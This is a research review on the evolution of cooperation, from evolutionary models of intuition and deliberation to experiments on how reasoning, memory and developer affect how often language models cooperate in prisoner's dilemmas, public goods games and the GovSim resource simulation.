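*A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation in cooperation* (Jagau and van Veelen, 2017) shows that the missing strategy, defecting by intuition and cooperating after deliberation, is absent because of an assumption about the cost of deliberation. When every cost is equally likely, lowering the highest cost agents will accept reduces the number who deliberate in proportion, and each reduction leads to another. With other distributions of costs, the process can stop. Suppose that, in the example where a fifth of games are repeated, deliberation costs less than 0.5 in 90% of games and more than 0.6 in the rest. If agents deliberate only when it costs less than 0.5, the gain from doing so is 0.2 × 3 × 0.9 = 0.54. Each agent will then accept a cost of up to 0.54, which covers the same 90% of games, so no agent changes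 its limit. Because these agents can tell the games apart when they deliberate, they cooperate in 90% of repeated games, even though the cooperative habit could not survive at this p.

A distribution of costs that cluster around a typical value, such as a normal distribution, can also have this effect. It seems at least as plausible as Bear and Rand's flat distribution, so the claim that deliberation can only undermine cooperation does not hold in general.

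In a summary for an Amsterdam seminar, Jagau and van Veelen (2016) describe two further changes to the model. In the first, the repeated game is played out round by round. In some equilibria, players then wait to see whether a second round begins instead of deliberating about whether the game is repeated. This is the cautious strategy that weakened the case of Delton and colleagues. In the second, agents can see whether a partner deliberates. They may then also avoid deliberating for strategic reasons, since a partner who stops to consider whether to cooperate may be looking for a chance to defect.

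Bear, Kagan and Rand reach a similar conclusion with a model in which intuition can help tell one-off games from repeated ones. When intuition does this fairly well, selection can favour an agent that follows it and defects in games that seem one-off. Such an agent sometimes defects in a repeated game by mistake, and deliberation corrects the mistake. Deliberation never raised cooperation in one-off games in any version of their model.

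Their agents may also ignore a distinction they can make without deliberating. Suppose again that b = 4 and c = 1, and that intuition is right 75% of the time. An agent loses 3 by wrongly defecting on a cooperative partner in a repeated game and 1 by wrongly cooperating in a one-off game. If more than half of games are repeated, an agent among cooperators does better to cooperate even when intuition indicates a one-off game. Errors in deliberation have a similar effect. When deliberation is right 90% of the time, it no longer raises the agent's payoff once three quarters of games are repeated, and the agent always cooperates.

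Deliberation may also lead agents to cooperate when they choose intuitively. In the simulations in *Assortativity in cognition*, agents cooperated more when deliberating agents met one another more often. The whole increase came from intuitive choices, since the cooperation rate under deliberation stayed the same.

### Habits carried between games

Agents may treat different games alike, as well as one-off and repeated versions of the same game. *Can Game(s) Theory Explain Culture?* (Bednar and Page, 2007) studies agents with limited cognitive capacity who play several different games at once. Because a separate strategy for each game takes up capacity, the agents reuse behaviour from one game in another. They act consistently across games, differ between populations, and sometimes use a strategy that does not suit the game they are playing. Bednar and Page offer this as an explanation of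 culture, but reusing behaviour does not in itself favour cooperation. An agent that mostly plays games in which taking as much as possible harms nobody may do the same in a social dilemma.

Agents may also know which game they are playing but not the current state of their surroundings. *The effect of environmental information on evolution of cooperation in stochastic games* (Kleshnina et al., 2023) examines games in which the players' choices change the state, as fishing changes the stock of fish. In some of these games, cooperation evolves only if players can observe the state, while in others it is most common when they cannot.

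A simpler game, in which chance picks the state, shows how both are possible. Let b be 4 in a repeated donation game, and let the cost c be 1 or 3 with equal probability in each round. Both players use grim trigger. If they see c before choosing, they can cooperate in every round only when δ is at least 0.6, because cooperation must be worthwhile even when c is 3. If they learn c only afterwards, they base their choice on the average cost of 2, and δ need only be 0.5. Ignorance helps here because players cannot tell in which rounds defection is most tempting. But when δ is between 0.4 and 0.5, informed players can still cooperate in the rounds where c is 1, while uninformed players cannot cooperate at all.

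### Less rational players in a stag hunt

In the models so far, an agent may lack information but makes good use of what it has. *Coordinating cooperation in stag-hunt game* (Bairagya and Chakraborty, 2025) instead limits how well agents reason. In a stag hunt, two hunters who cooperate by going after the stag get 1 each, and two who defect by hunting hare get 0 each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets S, which is below 0. One who hunts hare while the other goes after the stag gets T, which normally lies between 0 and 1. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, and fully rational players can get stuck defecting if each thinks the other is too unlikely to cooperate.

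Bairagya and Chakraborty compare such players with ones who imagine trying each action once. A player of this kind who believes that its partner will cooperate with probability x imagines a separate partner for each of its two actions, each cooperating with probability x, and picks the action with the better imagined result. Bairagya and Chakraborty also make T the lowest payoff of all, arguing that people care about their reputation and would rather be cheated than cheat.

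The effect of that change becomes clear from the chance that the imagining player cooperates under different payoffs:

| Game | Order of payoffs | Chance of cooperating | If x = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered stag hunt | 1 > 0 > S > T | x(2 − x) | 75% |
| Ordinary stag hunt | 1 > T ≥ 0 > S | x | 50% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > 1 > 0 > S | x(1 − x) | 25% |

In the altered game, the player cooperates more often than it expects its partner to. As both players adjust their beliefs, cooperation climbs to 100% from any starting point above zero. A fully rational player defects if it thinks its partner is too unlikely to cooperate, with a cut-off of about 29% for S = −1 and T = −1.5. In the simulations, populations of imagining players resisted rational invaders under every version of the altered payoffs, and over most of the payoff range they could also invade a rational population. The advantage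 weakened when players thought more, and those who imagined each action twice could end up in mutual defection again.

This result depends on the altered payoffs. In the ordinary stag hunt, the imagining player's behaviour only matches its belief, so imagining does not raise cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same way of thinking lowers cooperation. Bairagya and Chakraborty penalise players for exploiting a cooperator, which removes the temptation that defines a social dilemma. Their model therefore shows only that limited reasoning helps players coordinate once that temptation is gone.

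Agents with no limit on their reasoning can also cooperate if they value their partner's payoff. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (Salahshour and Couzin, 2025) studies fully rational agents who give some weight to their partner's payoff and can see how much weight their partner gives to theirs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that gives more than 40% of the weight to its partner's payoff would rather cooperate with a cooperator than exploit it. This concern for others evolves in the model even though reproduction depends only on each agent's own payoff.

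### Time pressure and intuition in people

Many people cooperate in anonymous one-off experiments. The social heuristics hypothesis of David Rand and colleagues explains this as a habit carried over from daily life. *Intuition and Deliberation in the Stag Hunt Game* describes the proposed mechanism, in which people who rely on intuition fail to recognize that the laboratory game is one-off. If so, people should cooperate more when they have less chance to think. Experimenters have tested this by hurrying participants, giving them digits to memorize while they decide, or asking them to trust their intuition.

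In *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, Rand (2016) combined 67 such studies, with 17,647 participants in total. Encouraging intuition over deliberation produced 17.3% more cooperation in games where acting selfishly always earned a player more, and no significant difference in games where cooperating could be in a player's own interest, which is how a dual-process cooperator would behave.

The evidence has since weakened considerably. In a 2017 registered replication report, Bouwmeester and colleagues had 21 laboratories repeat Rand, Greene and Nowak's time-pressure experiment, which used a four-player public goods game. Among all eligible participants, those under time pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait. Among participants who kept to the time limits, the hurried group contributed 10.37 points more. The second comparison is unreliable because people who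 answer too late may differ from the rest, as *The dual-process approach to human sociality* (Capraro, 2019) explains. Dropping them from only one group can create a difference that time pressure did not cause.

A later meta-analysis by Kvarven and colleagues (2020), *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, covered 82 experiments and 29,315 participants. It found a small positive effect overall, but no detectable effect without the six experiments in which participants were told to rely on emotion. Such instructions may lead participants to act as they think an emotional person is supposed to, a problem that Capraro also raises.

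In some experiments, however, people cooperated less when they were less able to deliberate, as in *Cognitive load decreases cooperation and moral punishment in a Prisoner's Dilemma game*. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* found that extreme time pressure made people more selfish, and suggests that cooperation may first rise and then fall as people lose the ability to deliberate. It argues that even using a habit takes some effort, because a person has to notice that an unfamiliar game resembles a familiar situation.

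These results make it unlikely that hurrying people reliably makes them more cooperative. They are weaker evidence against the idea that people carry a cooperative habit into one-off games, since someone who cooperates both by intuition and after reflection will cooperate with or without time pressure. Changing the habit is a better test of that idea. In *Habits of Virtue*, Peysakhovich and Rand (2016) had people first play repeated games that were either likely or unlikely to continue. People who had played the games likely to continue were then more generous in one-off games, but only if they tended to rely on heuristics.

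### What would count as the same mechanism in a language model

A language model may cooperate in a one-off game because its developers trained it to be helpful. To show that it cooperates because it cannot tell a one-off game from a repeated one, an experimenter would have to vary how clearly the prompt distinguishes the two. Some prompts could state whether the players will meet again, while others could give only a probability or an indirect clue, such as a partner who lives nearby. If the model cooperates because it confuses the two kinds of game, it should cooperate less in one-off games as the prompt makes it clearer that the players will not meet again. The partner would need a recognizable identity throughout, since an agent can play tit-for-tat only with a partner it recognizes.

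Cooperation by an agent that is unsure whether a game will repeat is not by itself evidence of limited capacity. Suppose b = 3, c = 1, repeated games last ten rounds, and the agent expects its partner to play tit-for-tat. If it must choose between tit-for-tat and constant defection, it should cooperate whenever the chance of a repeated game exceeds 5.6%. An agent that cooperates when that chance is 16% may therefore have calculated correctly. One that still cooperates when the prompt rules out another meeting has either overlooked that information or has some other reason to cooperate. Asking the model how many rounds it expects would help distinguish these cases.

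Experimenters could find out where a habit came from by training copies of one model on different mixtures of one-off and repeated games, then giving every copy the same one-off game. If the copies carry over habits that suited their training, those trained mostly on repeated games should cooperate more.

The agents of Liu and colleagues knew that another round was very likely, so their cooperation is little evidence for or against this mechanism. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) comes closer to testing it by varying the probability that a repeated prisoner's dilemma ends after each round. OpenAI's models remained highly cooperative even where this greatly reduced their scores, while Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents. In the explanations they wrote for their moves, the models considered how long the game was likely to last.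 Since the cooperative models were aware that a game might be short, their behavior suggests a general disposition to cooperate more than an inability to tell the situations apart.

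## Do language models cooperate less when they reason more?

Experimenters can hurry people or load their memory, but they cannot know how much thinking this prevents. With a language model, they can control explicit reasoning directly by asking for more steps or switching on a reasoning mode. Rand, Greene and Nowak's time-pressure experiment suggested that people cooperate less when they think more, but later studies failed to confirm this. Li and Shirado found that language models cooperated less when they reasoned more, though other experiments suggest that this depends on the model and the game.

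### One-off games

Li and Shirado first had GPT-4o play a single round of their four-player public goods game, in which each player has 100 points to contribute or keep. When GPT-4o answered in a single step, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. The rate dropped to roughly 40% when it had to write five or six steps of reasoning first, and only a little further, to 33%, with 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer cut contributions by a similar amount, 57.7%.

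Only the prompt changed, so the added reasoning must have caused the fall in cooperation. But its content may have mattered more than its length. In one five-step trial, GPT-4o worked out the consequences of contributing and of keeping its points, compared them, and finished with a step about uncertainty and maximizing self-interest. Once the model has written that self-interest is the aim, keeping the points is the better choice. A comparison with equally long reasoning about the group's total earnings would show whether reasoning itself lowers cooperation or only reasoning about one's own payoff.

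Li and Shirado then compared ten models from five developers, again with 100 trials each. In their prisoner's dilemma, a player could give up 100 points to give the partner 200. The table gives the share of trials in which each model cooperated, first without explicit reasoning and then with it.

| Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o and o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% |
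| Google Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% |
| Anthropic Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking off and on | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% |
| Alibaba Qwen3-30B, extended thinking off and on | 100%, 0% | 64%, 0% |

Cooperation was lower with explicit reasoning in every row, but the drop ranged from 3 to 100 points. DeepSeek-V3 hardly cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without explicit reasoning. In a third game, where the model divided 100 points between itself and a partner, the reasoning version gave less in all five model families.

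Three further games tested whether models would pay to punish unfair behaviour. Such punishment can help sustain cooperation when people play repeatedly. After watching one player take points from another, GPT-4o paid to punish the taker in 98% of trials, while the reasoning model o1 did so in 59%. But DeepSeek-R1, also a reasoning model, punished the taker in every trial, slightly more often than V3, and required larger offers than V3 did before accepting a split of 100 points. A model that never cooperates may therefore still punish others for unfairness.

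Li and Shirado did not tell the models whether more rounds would follow, so defection was not clearly the best choice in these games. In this prisoner's dilemma, grim trigger can support cooperation if the chance of another round is at least one half. A model that defects has judged more rounds unlikely, expected its partner to defect anyway, or ignored the future.

In *Beyond Nash Equilibrium: Bounded Rationality of LLMs and Humans in Strategic Decision-making*, Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025) stated the chance of another round. Each player earned 65 for mutual cooperation and 35 for mutual defection, while a lone defector earned 100 and its partner 10. Some games lasted one, two or four rounds, and others continued after each round with a probability of 0, 0.5 or 0.75. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated in at most 1.6% of its choices under any condition, and o1 in at most 9%.

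At a continuation probability of 0.75, defection is not always the best choice, even for a selfish player. Two grim-trigger players can each expect 260 points over the whole game, while a player who defects against grim trigger from the start can expect only 205. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, but each player can then expect only 140 points. Yet at that probability o1 cooperated 4.3% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 0.8%, compared with 37.6% for people in the experiment that Zheng and colleagues copied.

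Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking on, cooperated in 25% to 66% of its choices. It cooperated 25% of the time when the prompt said that the game would last one round, but 62.5% of the time when the prompt described the same game as continuing with a probability of zero. For the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the figures were 37.5% and 100%. People cooperated about 10% of the time in both versions. The mention of continuation may have led both Claude models to treat a one-off game as a repeated one, even when Claude 3.7 reasoned explicitly. The previous section's models of cooperation rely on this kind of confusion.

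### Repeated play in groups

Li and Shirado had GPT-4o and o1 play ten rounds of the public goods game in groups of four to see what happens when players can respond to one another. The players saw all earlier choices and earnings, but were told in the prompt only that "future interactions are uncertain".

Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents gained 740. Each contribution added 100 points to a group's total, and a group could gain at most 4,000. The GPT-4o agents therefore cooperated almost every time, and the o1 agents less than a fifth of the time. Each o1 agent added to a group lowered the group's total gain.

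In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o at first because it benefited from contributions it did not match. The GPT-4o agents then contributed less, and their contributions fell faster when they faced more o1 agents. The o1 agents contributed somewhat more than they did among themselves, but not enough to offset the decline. With two agents of each kind, cooperation started at 57.5% and settled below 50%. GPT-4o's cooperation therefore depended partly on what the other agents did, and it lasted only in groups made up entirely of GPT-4o agents.

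*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. In each round, an agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish one another or a group without sanctions, and then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. Each group's contributions were multiplied by 1.6 and divided among its members. If all seven agents joined one group, a contributor got back about 0.23 of each token. Each token spent on rewarding an agent gave it one token, and each token spent on punishing an agent took three from it. Without sanctions, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if all contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

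| Model | Explicit reasoning | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 18.7 | 99.6% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | No | 14.9 | 58.9% | 41.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | No | 14.3 | 98.5% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o | No | 13.7 | 97.5% | 48.1 |
| o3-mini, high effort | Yes | 12.6 | 70.5% | 37.0 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Yes | 11.1 | 100% | 41.5 |
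| o3-mini, low effort | Yes | 9.3 | 42.9% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | Yes | 9.2 | 47.6% | 43.5 |
| o1-mini | Yes | 5.4 | 28.0% | 39.8 |

Every model without explicit reasoning contributed more than any model with it. Llama 3.3 70B contributed slightly more than the 18.3 tokens people averaged in the experiment that served as the template. Groups of o1-mini agents gradually reduced their contributions towards zero, while o3-mini at low and medium reasoning effort kept contributing about half its tokens whatever the others did.

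With more reasoning effort, however, o3-mini agents contributed more, the opposite of what the comparison between models suggests. They also punished more, which lowered their earnings because each token spent on punishment reduces the group's total by four. At high effort they earned less than agents who contribute nothing and never punish. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran that setting only once, so the trend may be due to chance. Even so, it is a reason not to treat higher contributions as better results for the group.

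The agents' written explanations suggest why they chose differently. In one round, Llama wrote that contributing all 20 tokens would maximize the project's earnings and, by extension, its own. The claim about its own earnings ignores the low return on each token, although Llama also cited the rewards that a large contribution might earn it. An o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions wrote, correctly, that contributing nothing maximized its payoff. If these explanations reflect how the models decide, which they may not, Llama cooperated partly because it misjudged the incentives.

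o1-mini may have defected because it recalled a known solution rather than because it analyzed the game better. In *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, Teo (2026) argues that models retrieve the solutions of well-known games from textbooks and papers in their training data instead of working them out. If so, rewording the game should change the choice. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues replaced the standard description with a story for Llama and o1-mini, and each model largely kept to its earlier pattern. This is evidence against a simple reliance on familiar wording, but a model may also recognize a familiar game inside a new story.

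### Separating reasoning from size and training

GPT-4o and o1 differ in more than the text they write before answering. OpenAI trained o1 to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs. The two models may also differ in size and in the cooperative tendencies they acquired from alignment training, in which developers teach a model how to behave towards people. Any of these differences could change how often a model cooperates. Li and Shirado assume that the paired models share similar foundations, but acknowledge that there may be other differences. The problem is greater in *The Curse of Rationality in Dynamic Public Goods Games*, which attributes free-riding to strong reasoning after comparing two models from different developers, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B.

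The Claude and Qwen rows of Li and Shirado's table compare a single model with its reasoning mode on and off, which keeps size and training the same. Their prompting experiment on GPT-4o also varies reasoning within one model. Turning reasoning on eliminated cooperation in Qwen3-30B but lowered it by only a few points in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Explicit reasoning can therefore cause defection by itself, but the size of the effect depends on how the model was trained.

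*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) compared 25 models in 38 games and found that turning on extended thinking had almost no effect on cooperation. Across ten cooperation games, most of them played for ten rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time without extended thinking and 39.3% with it. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time without it and 26.5% with it. Both differences are within the margin of error. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than V3 (36.6% against 31.0%), although it had cooperated less than V3 in Li and Shirado's one-off games.

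Repetition may explain part of the contrast. In a one-off game, comparing the two payoffs leads to defection, but in a ten-round game it can also show how much a partner's retaliation would reduce later payoffs. The models also differ, so confirming this would require testing one model in both kinds of game. The CoopEval benchmark found that recent models defect in one-off games with or without explicit reasoning, so these games may no longer be informative for such models. The amount of past play in the prompt could also matter, and Liu and colleagues tested this by removing explicit reasoning from agents with long histories.

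None of these designs isolates the effect of reinforcement learning, because a model with its reasoning mode turned on reasons the way it was trained to. Li and Shirado suggest that this training may favour competition, because many of the tasks used to test reasoning models resemble exams or board games, where success means doing better than others. A model could then carry a competitive habit into games where both players can gain. To test this, a developer would have to compare versions of one model from before and after reinforcement learning, with explicit reasoning turned off in both.

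### Differences between developers

The 25 models in Affonso's comparison were about equally good at coordination and competition, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Affonso concludes that the developer explains more of this variation than size, reasoning or model generation, and attributes it to differences in alignment training.

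The evidence for this ranking is descriptive and includes no formal test. The developer accounts for about 40% of the variance between models in the published rates, but seven randomly drawn groups of the same sizes would account for about 25% on average. The explicit-reasoning label accounts for only about 1%, but it is unreliable because Affonso applies it to only three models. It leaves out GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano, which also reason before they answer and were the two least cooperative models.

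The effect of model size on cooperation is hard to assess here because the larger models faced different opponents. Affonso had 16 mostly small models play against one another and against fixed strategies such as tit-for-tat, while nine larger models played only against the fixed strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated far more than Claude Haiku 4.5, but its partners also cooperated more often, in 72% of the rounds it responded to, compared with 50% for Haiku's partners. After a partner cooperated, Opus cooperated 93% of the time and Haiku 69%, a smaller difference than the one between their overall cooperation rates.

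From older to newer models, cooperation fell among OpenAI's small models (from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano) but rose among Google's Flash models (from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8% for Gemini 3). If greater capability alone determined cooperation, it should have changed in the same direction in both series.

Models also differed in how they handled a known last round. The prompt stated that the game had ten rounds and which round it was, so the models did not have to keep count. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in round 9 and never in round 10. GPT-4.1, which does not use explicit reasoning, fell from 47% to 1.5% over the same two rounds. Both took only the first step of backward induction, since full backward induction implies defecting from round 1. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in round 10. It may value cooperation for its own sake, or it may not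 apply backward induction to this choice. As Affonso notes, the experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. The distinction matters because a user could rely on a stable preference for cooperation, whereas a failure to reason ahead might disappear in the next model.

### When thinking ahead protects a shared resource

In some dilemmas, agents need to think ahead to see what they would gain by holding back. *Cooperate or Collapse*, by Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), introduced GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a resource for up to 12 months. In the fishing version, a lake holds at most 100 tons of fish. The agents choose their catches privately, see everyone's results, and then talk. The remaining fish double each month up to the lake's limit, but if fewer than 5 tons are left, the stock collapses. If the lake starts full, the five agents can catch a total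 of 50 tons a month indefinitely.

Suppose one agent takes 11 tons instead of its share of 10. The group leaves 49 tons, which double to 98. For the lake to refill to 100 tons, the group must catch 48 tons the next month instead of 50, which is 0.4 tons less for each agent if all five share the cut equally. The greedy agent still gains 0.6 tons overall, so the dilemma remains. But if everyone takes 20 tons in the first month, nothing is left for the other 11 months, and even a selfish agent that thinks ahead would want to avoid that.

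Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this and two similar settings. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus at 46.7% and GPT-4-turbo at 40%. Most of the smaller models never succeeded, and Llama-3-8B exhausted the resource in the first month every time. Llama-3-70B did no better, so size alone was not enough. Piatti and colleagues traced most failures to the models' inability to work out the long-term effects of a large catch.

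One of their remedies gave agents that missing calculation. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the prompt, which stated that the resource would shrink the next month if everyone took more than a given sustainable amount. Groups that received this sentence survived significantly longer. It may also have worked as a moral appeal, because it leads agents to imagine everyone acting as they do.

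When Piatti and colleagues added a newcomer to groups of GPT-4o agents, the survival rate fell from 53.3% to 33.3%. The newcomer was an agent whose only goal was its own profit and that had not seen the earlier months. In some runs, the original agents persuaded it to take less.

Van Erven, Zafeirakis and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Cooperate or Collapse*, reproduced the advantage of larger models and also tested models trained for reasoning, including DeepSeek-R1. These did better than general-purpose models of similar size. DeepSeek-R1 was therefore in the more successful group, although it almost never cooperates in one-off games. The comparison roughly controls for size, but it doesn't separate the effect of explicit reasoning from that of the training that produced it.

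In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) switched extended thinking on and off in eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini. Rehm's version of GovSim lets the five agents write laws as computer code and vote on them. In the harshest setting, the lake shrinks until it can supply only 28 units of fish a round. Each agent needs 7 units to survive, so the lake can support only four of the five.

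Only one group in 40 reached the end with no member starving when agents lacked extended thinking, compared with 11 when they had it. All 11 expelled members. Extended thinking made agents more likely both to propose laws expelling members and to pass them. Overfishing also fell, but most groups still failed. When Rehm instead gave groups a shared reserve of 100 units, 11 of 40 also succeeded, and ten of those kept all five members. Extended thinking therefore helped groups stay within the lake's limits, but to the detriment of the members they expelled. Whether this counts as more cooperation depends on whether cooperation is judged by the group's survival or by how its members treat one another.

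### More sophisticated agents under scarcity

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) reports that more sophisticated agents do worse when a resource is scarce and better when it is plentiful. Each round, seven agents decide whether to use a resource that can serve only C of them. If at most C agents try to use it, they each gain a point and the others each lose one. If more than C try, the rewards are reversed.

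The agents ran on small, older language models, with 124 to 410 million parameters. Each model received the recent levels of demand as a string of digits and predicted the next one. From this prediction, a program calculated the probability q that demand would stay within capacity. A number p, between 0 and 1, then determined how far the agent followed the prediction, so that it tried to use the resource with probability

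pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If q is 0.8, an agent with p = 1 tries 80% of the time and an agent with p = 0 tries 20% of the time.

"Sophistication" in this experiment means using different language models, letting p change in response to rewards, and letting agents form groups with others whose p is similar. It does not refer to explicit reasoning, and the reinforcement learning adjusts only p, not the language model. In the simplest population, each agent independently tries to use the resource with probability C/7, so average demand equals capacity.

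The most sophisticated agents usually split into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. A group of three that acts together overloads the resource if the capacity C is 2, but fits if C is 4. The curves for simple and sophisticated populations therefore cross where capacity is about half the number of agents. Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

At a capacity of C = 1, the sophisticated population overloaded the resource 91.5% of the time, compared with about 26% for agents that each chose independently with a probability of one in seven. Agents that followed their model's prediction still won 84% of rounds, mostly by holding back while others used the resource. When capacity was well above half the population, the sophisticated agents almost never overloaded the resource, while independent agents did so about 36% of the time at C = 5. Forming groups helped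 when capacity was scarce, because it kept all seven agents from acting together, but it made overloads slightly more common when capacity was plentiful.

The simple agents succeeded partly because the designer gave them the right probability in advance. The game also differs from a social dilemma, because neither choice is always better for the individual. An agent does best by doing the opposite of the crowd, so overloads result more from poor coordination than from selfishness. Johnson reports that Mori and colleagues had GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the same game and found that the larger, more capable models did worse. The models come from three developers, so differences in training could explain the result as easily as differences in size.

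## Do language models cooperate better when they remember less?

Reciprocity requires some memory, because a player can respond only to behaviour it knows about. But a longer record also preserves old defections, so more memory is not necessarily better. *Limited memory can be beneficial for the evolution of cooperation* (Horváth, Kovářík and Mengel, 2012) describes a network model in which societies with strongly limited memory cooperate more than those with larger memories. *Limited memory optimizes cooperation in social dilemma experiments* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tests the idea on people.

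In one experiment, 368 students played a prisoner's dilemma for 150 rounds in groups of eight. A student earned 3 for exploiting a partner, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited. Partners changed at random every round and stayed anonymous, so the students could not keep track of one another. The screen showed each pair what they had done in their most recent meetings with each other, covering between zero and four meetings depending on the group.

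Cooperation fell from about half of all choices to about a tenth when students had no record, but ended above half with a record of any length. It was highest, at about 60%, when students saw two meetings. That was significantly higher than with no record or a record of four meetings, but not significantly higher than with one or three. The experiment is therefore better evidence that a short memory helps cooperation than that a memory of exactly two meetings is best.

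Most of the students cooperated conditionally. In the model that Ma and colleagues fitted to their results, a conditional cooperator who sees L past meetings, in n of which the partner cooperated, cooperates with probability

p = (n/L)^(0.097L) × (1 − 0.3^L)

If the partner has always cooperated, this probability rises from 91% with two remembered meetings to 99% with four. If the partner has cooperated only half the time, the same increase in memory lowers it from 80% to 76%. In this model, a longer memory helps pairs with a record of steady cooperation and hurts pairs with a mixed one.

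### Histories of up to 80 rounds

In *The Memory Curse*, Liu and colleagues gave language models much longer records. They tested seven open models: Gemma-3-12B from Google, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B from OpenAI, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout from Meta, Mistral-7B, and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from Alibaba. Two or three copies of the same model played together, and each saw the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers prompted the models to reason explicitly before each choice.

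Each model played four games. The prisoner's dilemma used the students' payoffs multiplied by 100, and the public goods game had three players and a multiplier of 1.5.

In the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim 2, 3, 4 or 5 points. If the claims match, both players get that amount. Otherwise both get the lower claim, plus 2 for the player who made it and minus 2 for the other. Two players who claim 5 get 5 each, but if one drops to 4, that player gets 6 and the other gets 2. A player also gains by undercutting a claim of 4 or 3, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 2. Liu and colleagues counted only a claim of 5 as cooperation.

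In a typical trust game, one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. Liu and colleagues used a simultaneous version close to a prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. Their written rules give the two roles different payoffs when only one player cooperates, but the rewards they report match a symmetric game in which the lone defector earns 20 and its partner earns 2.

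The stated chance of another round was 99%, and no game could exceed 500 rounds. The agents did not know which round would be the last, so a short memory could not help cooperation by preventing them from counting towards the end, as it does in the theory of finite automata. The reported total of 378,000 reasoning texts equals 500 for each of the 756 runs, which suggests that every run reached the limit. If the chance of another round had really been 99%, fewer than one game in a hundred would have lasted that long.

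The table gives cooperation rates in percent for five of the 28 combinations of model and game, and the average for all 28.

| Model and game | No history | 1 round | 2 rounds | 10 rounds | 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 47.4 | 99.1 | 92.1 | 23.4 | 20.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, prisoner's dilemma | 42.3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 3.4 | 82.8 | 92.7 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
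| Gemma-3-12B, public goods game | 8.2 | 0.0 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 14.5 | 21.8 | 37.8 | 39.3 | 34.8 |
| Average of all 28 | 23 | 72 | 77 | 62 | 50 |

On average, agents cooperated most with two rounds of history, as the students did with two meetings. The agents also cooperated about twice as often with 80 rounds of history as with none. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models defect in one-off dilemmas. A game without memory is in effect a series of one-off games, so the low cooperation without history fits that finding.

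Cooperation was lower with 80 rounds of history than with two in 18 of the 28 combinations, by 3 to 85 percentage points. Liu and colleagues class the other ten as immune because cooperation stayed at 95% or more at every history length. The data in their appendix support this for only nine of the ten, and only from two rounds upwards. In the tenth, Qwen2.5-Coder in the trust game, cooperation fell to 90.2% at ten rounds but reached 98.3% at 80.

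"Immune" may also be too strong a word for the nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, four of the models cooperated 100% of the time at every history length of one round or more. Their agents had no defections to remember, so these games don't test how they would react to one. One of the four, GPT-OSS-120B, almost stopped cooperating in the trust game.

The drops in cooperation also reduced rewards by different amounts. Qwen2.5-Coder's cooperation in the traveller's dilemma dropped from 88.9% to 8.0%, but its average reward fell only from 4.85 to 3.97. The agents had mostly moved from claiming 5 to claiming 4, which counts as defection but yields nearly twice the equilibrium reward of 2. In the trust game, Gemma's reward fell from 8.59 to 5.19, most of the way to the 4 points that mutual defection yields.

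### Replacing the old records

A long history could harm cooperation either because models handle long prompts badly or because of what the history contains. To separate the two, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds in the trust game but replaced the older rounds with invented ones in which both players had cooperated. The table compares the results with those from genuine histories.

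| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented rounds and 2 real ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
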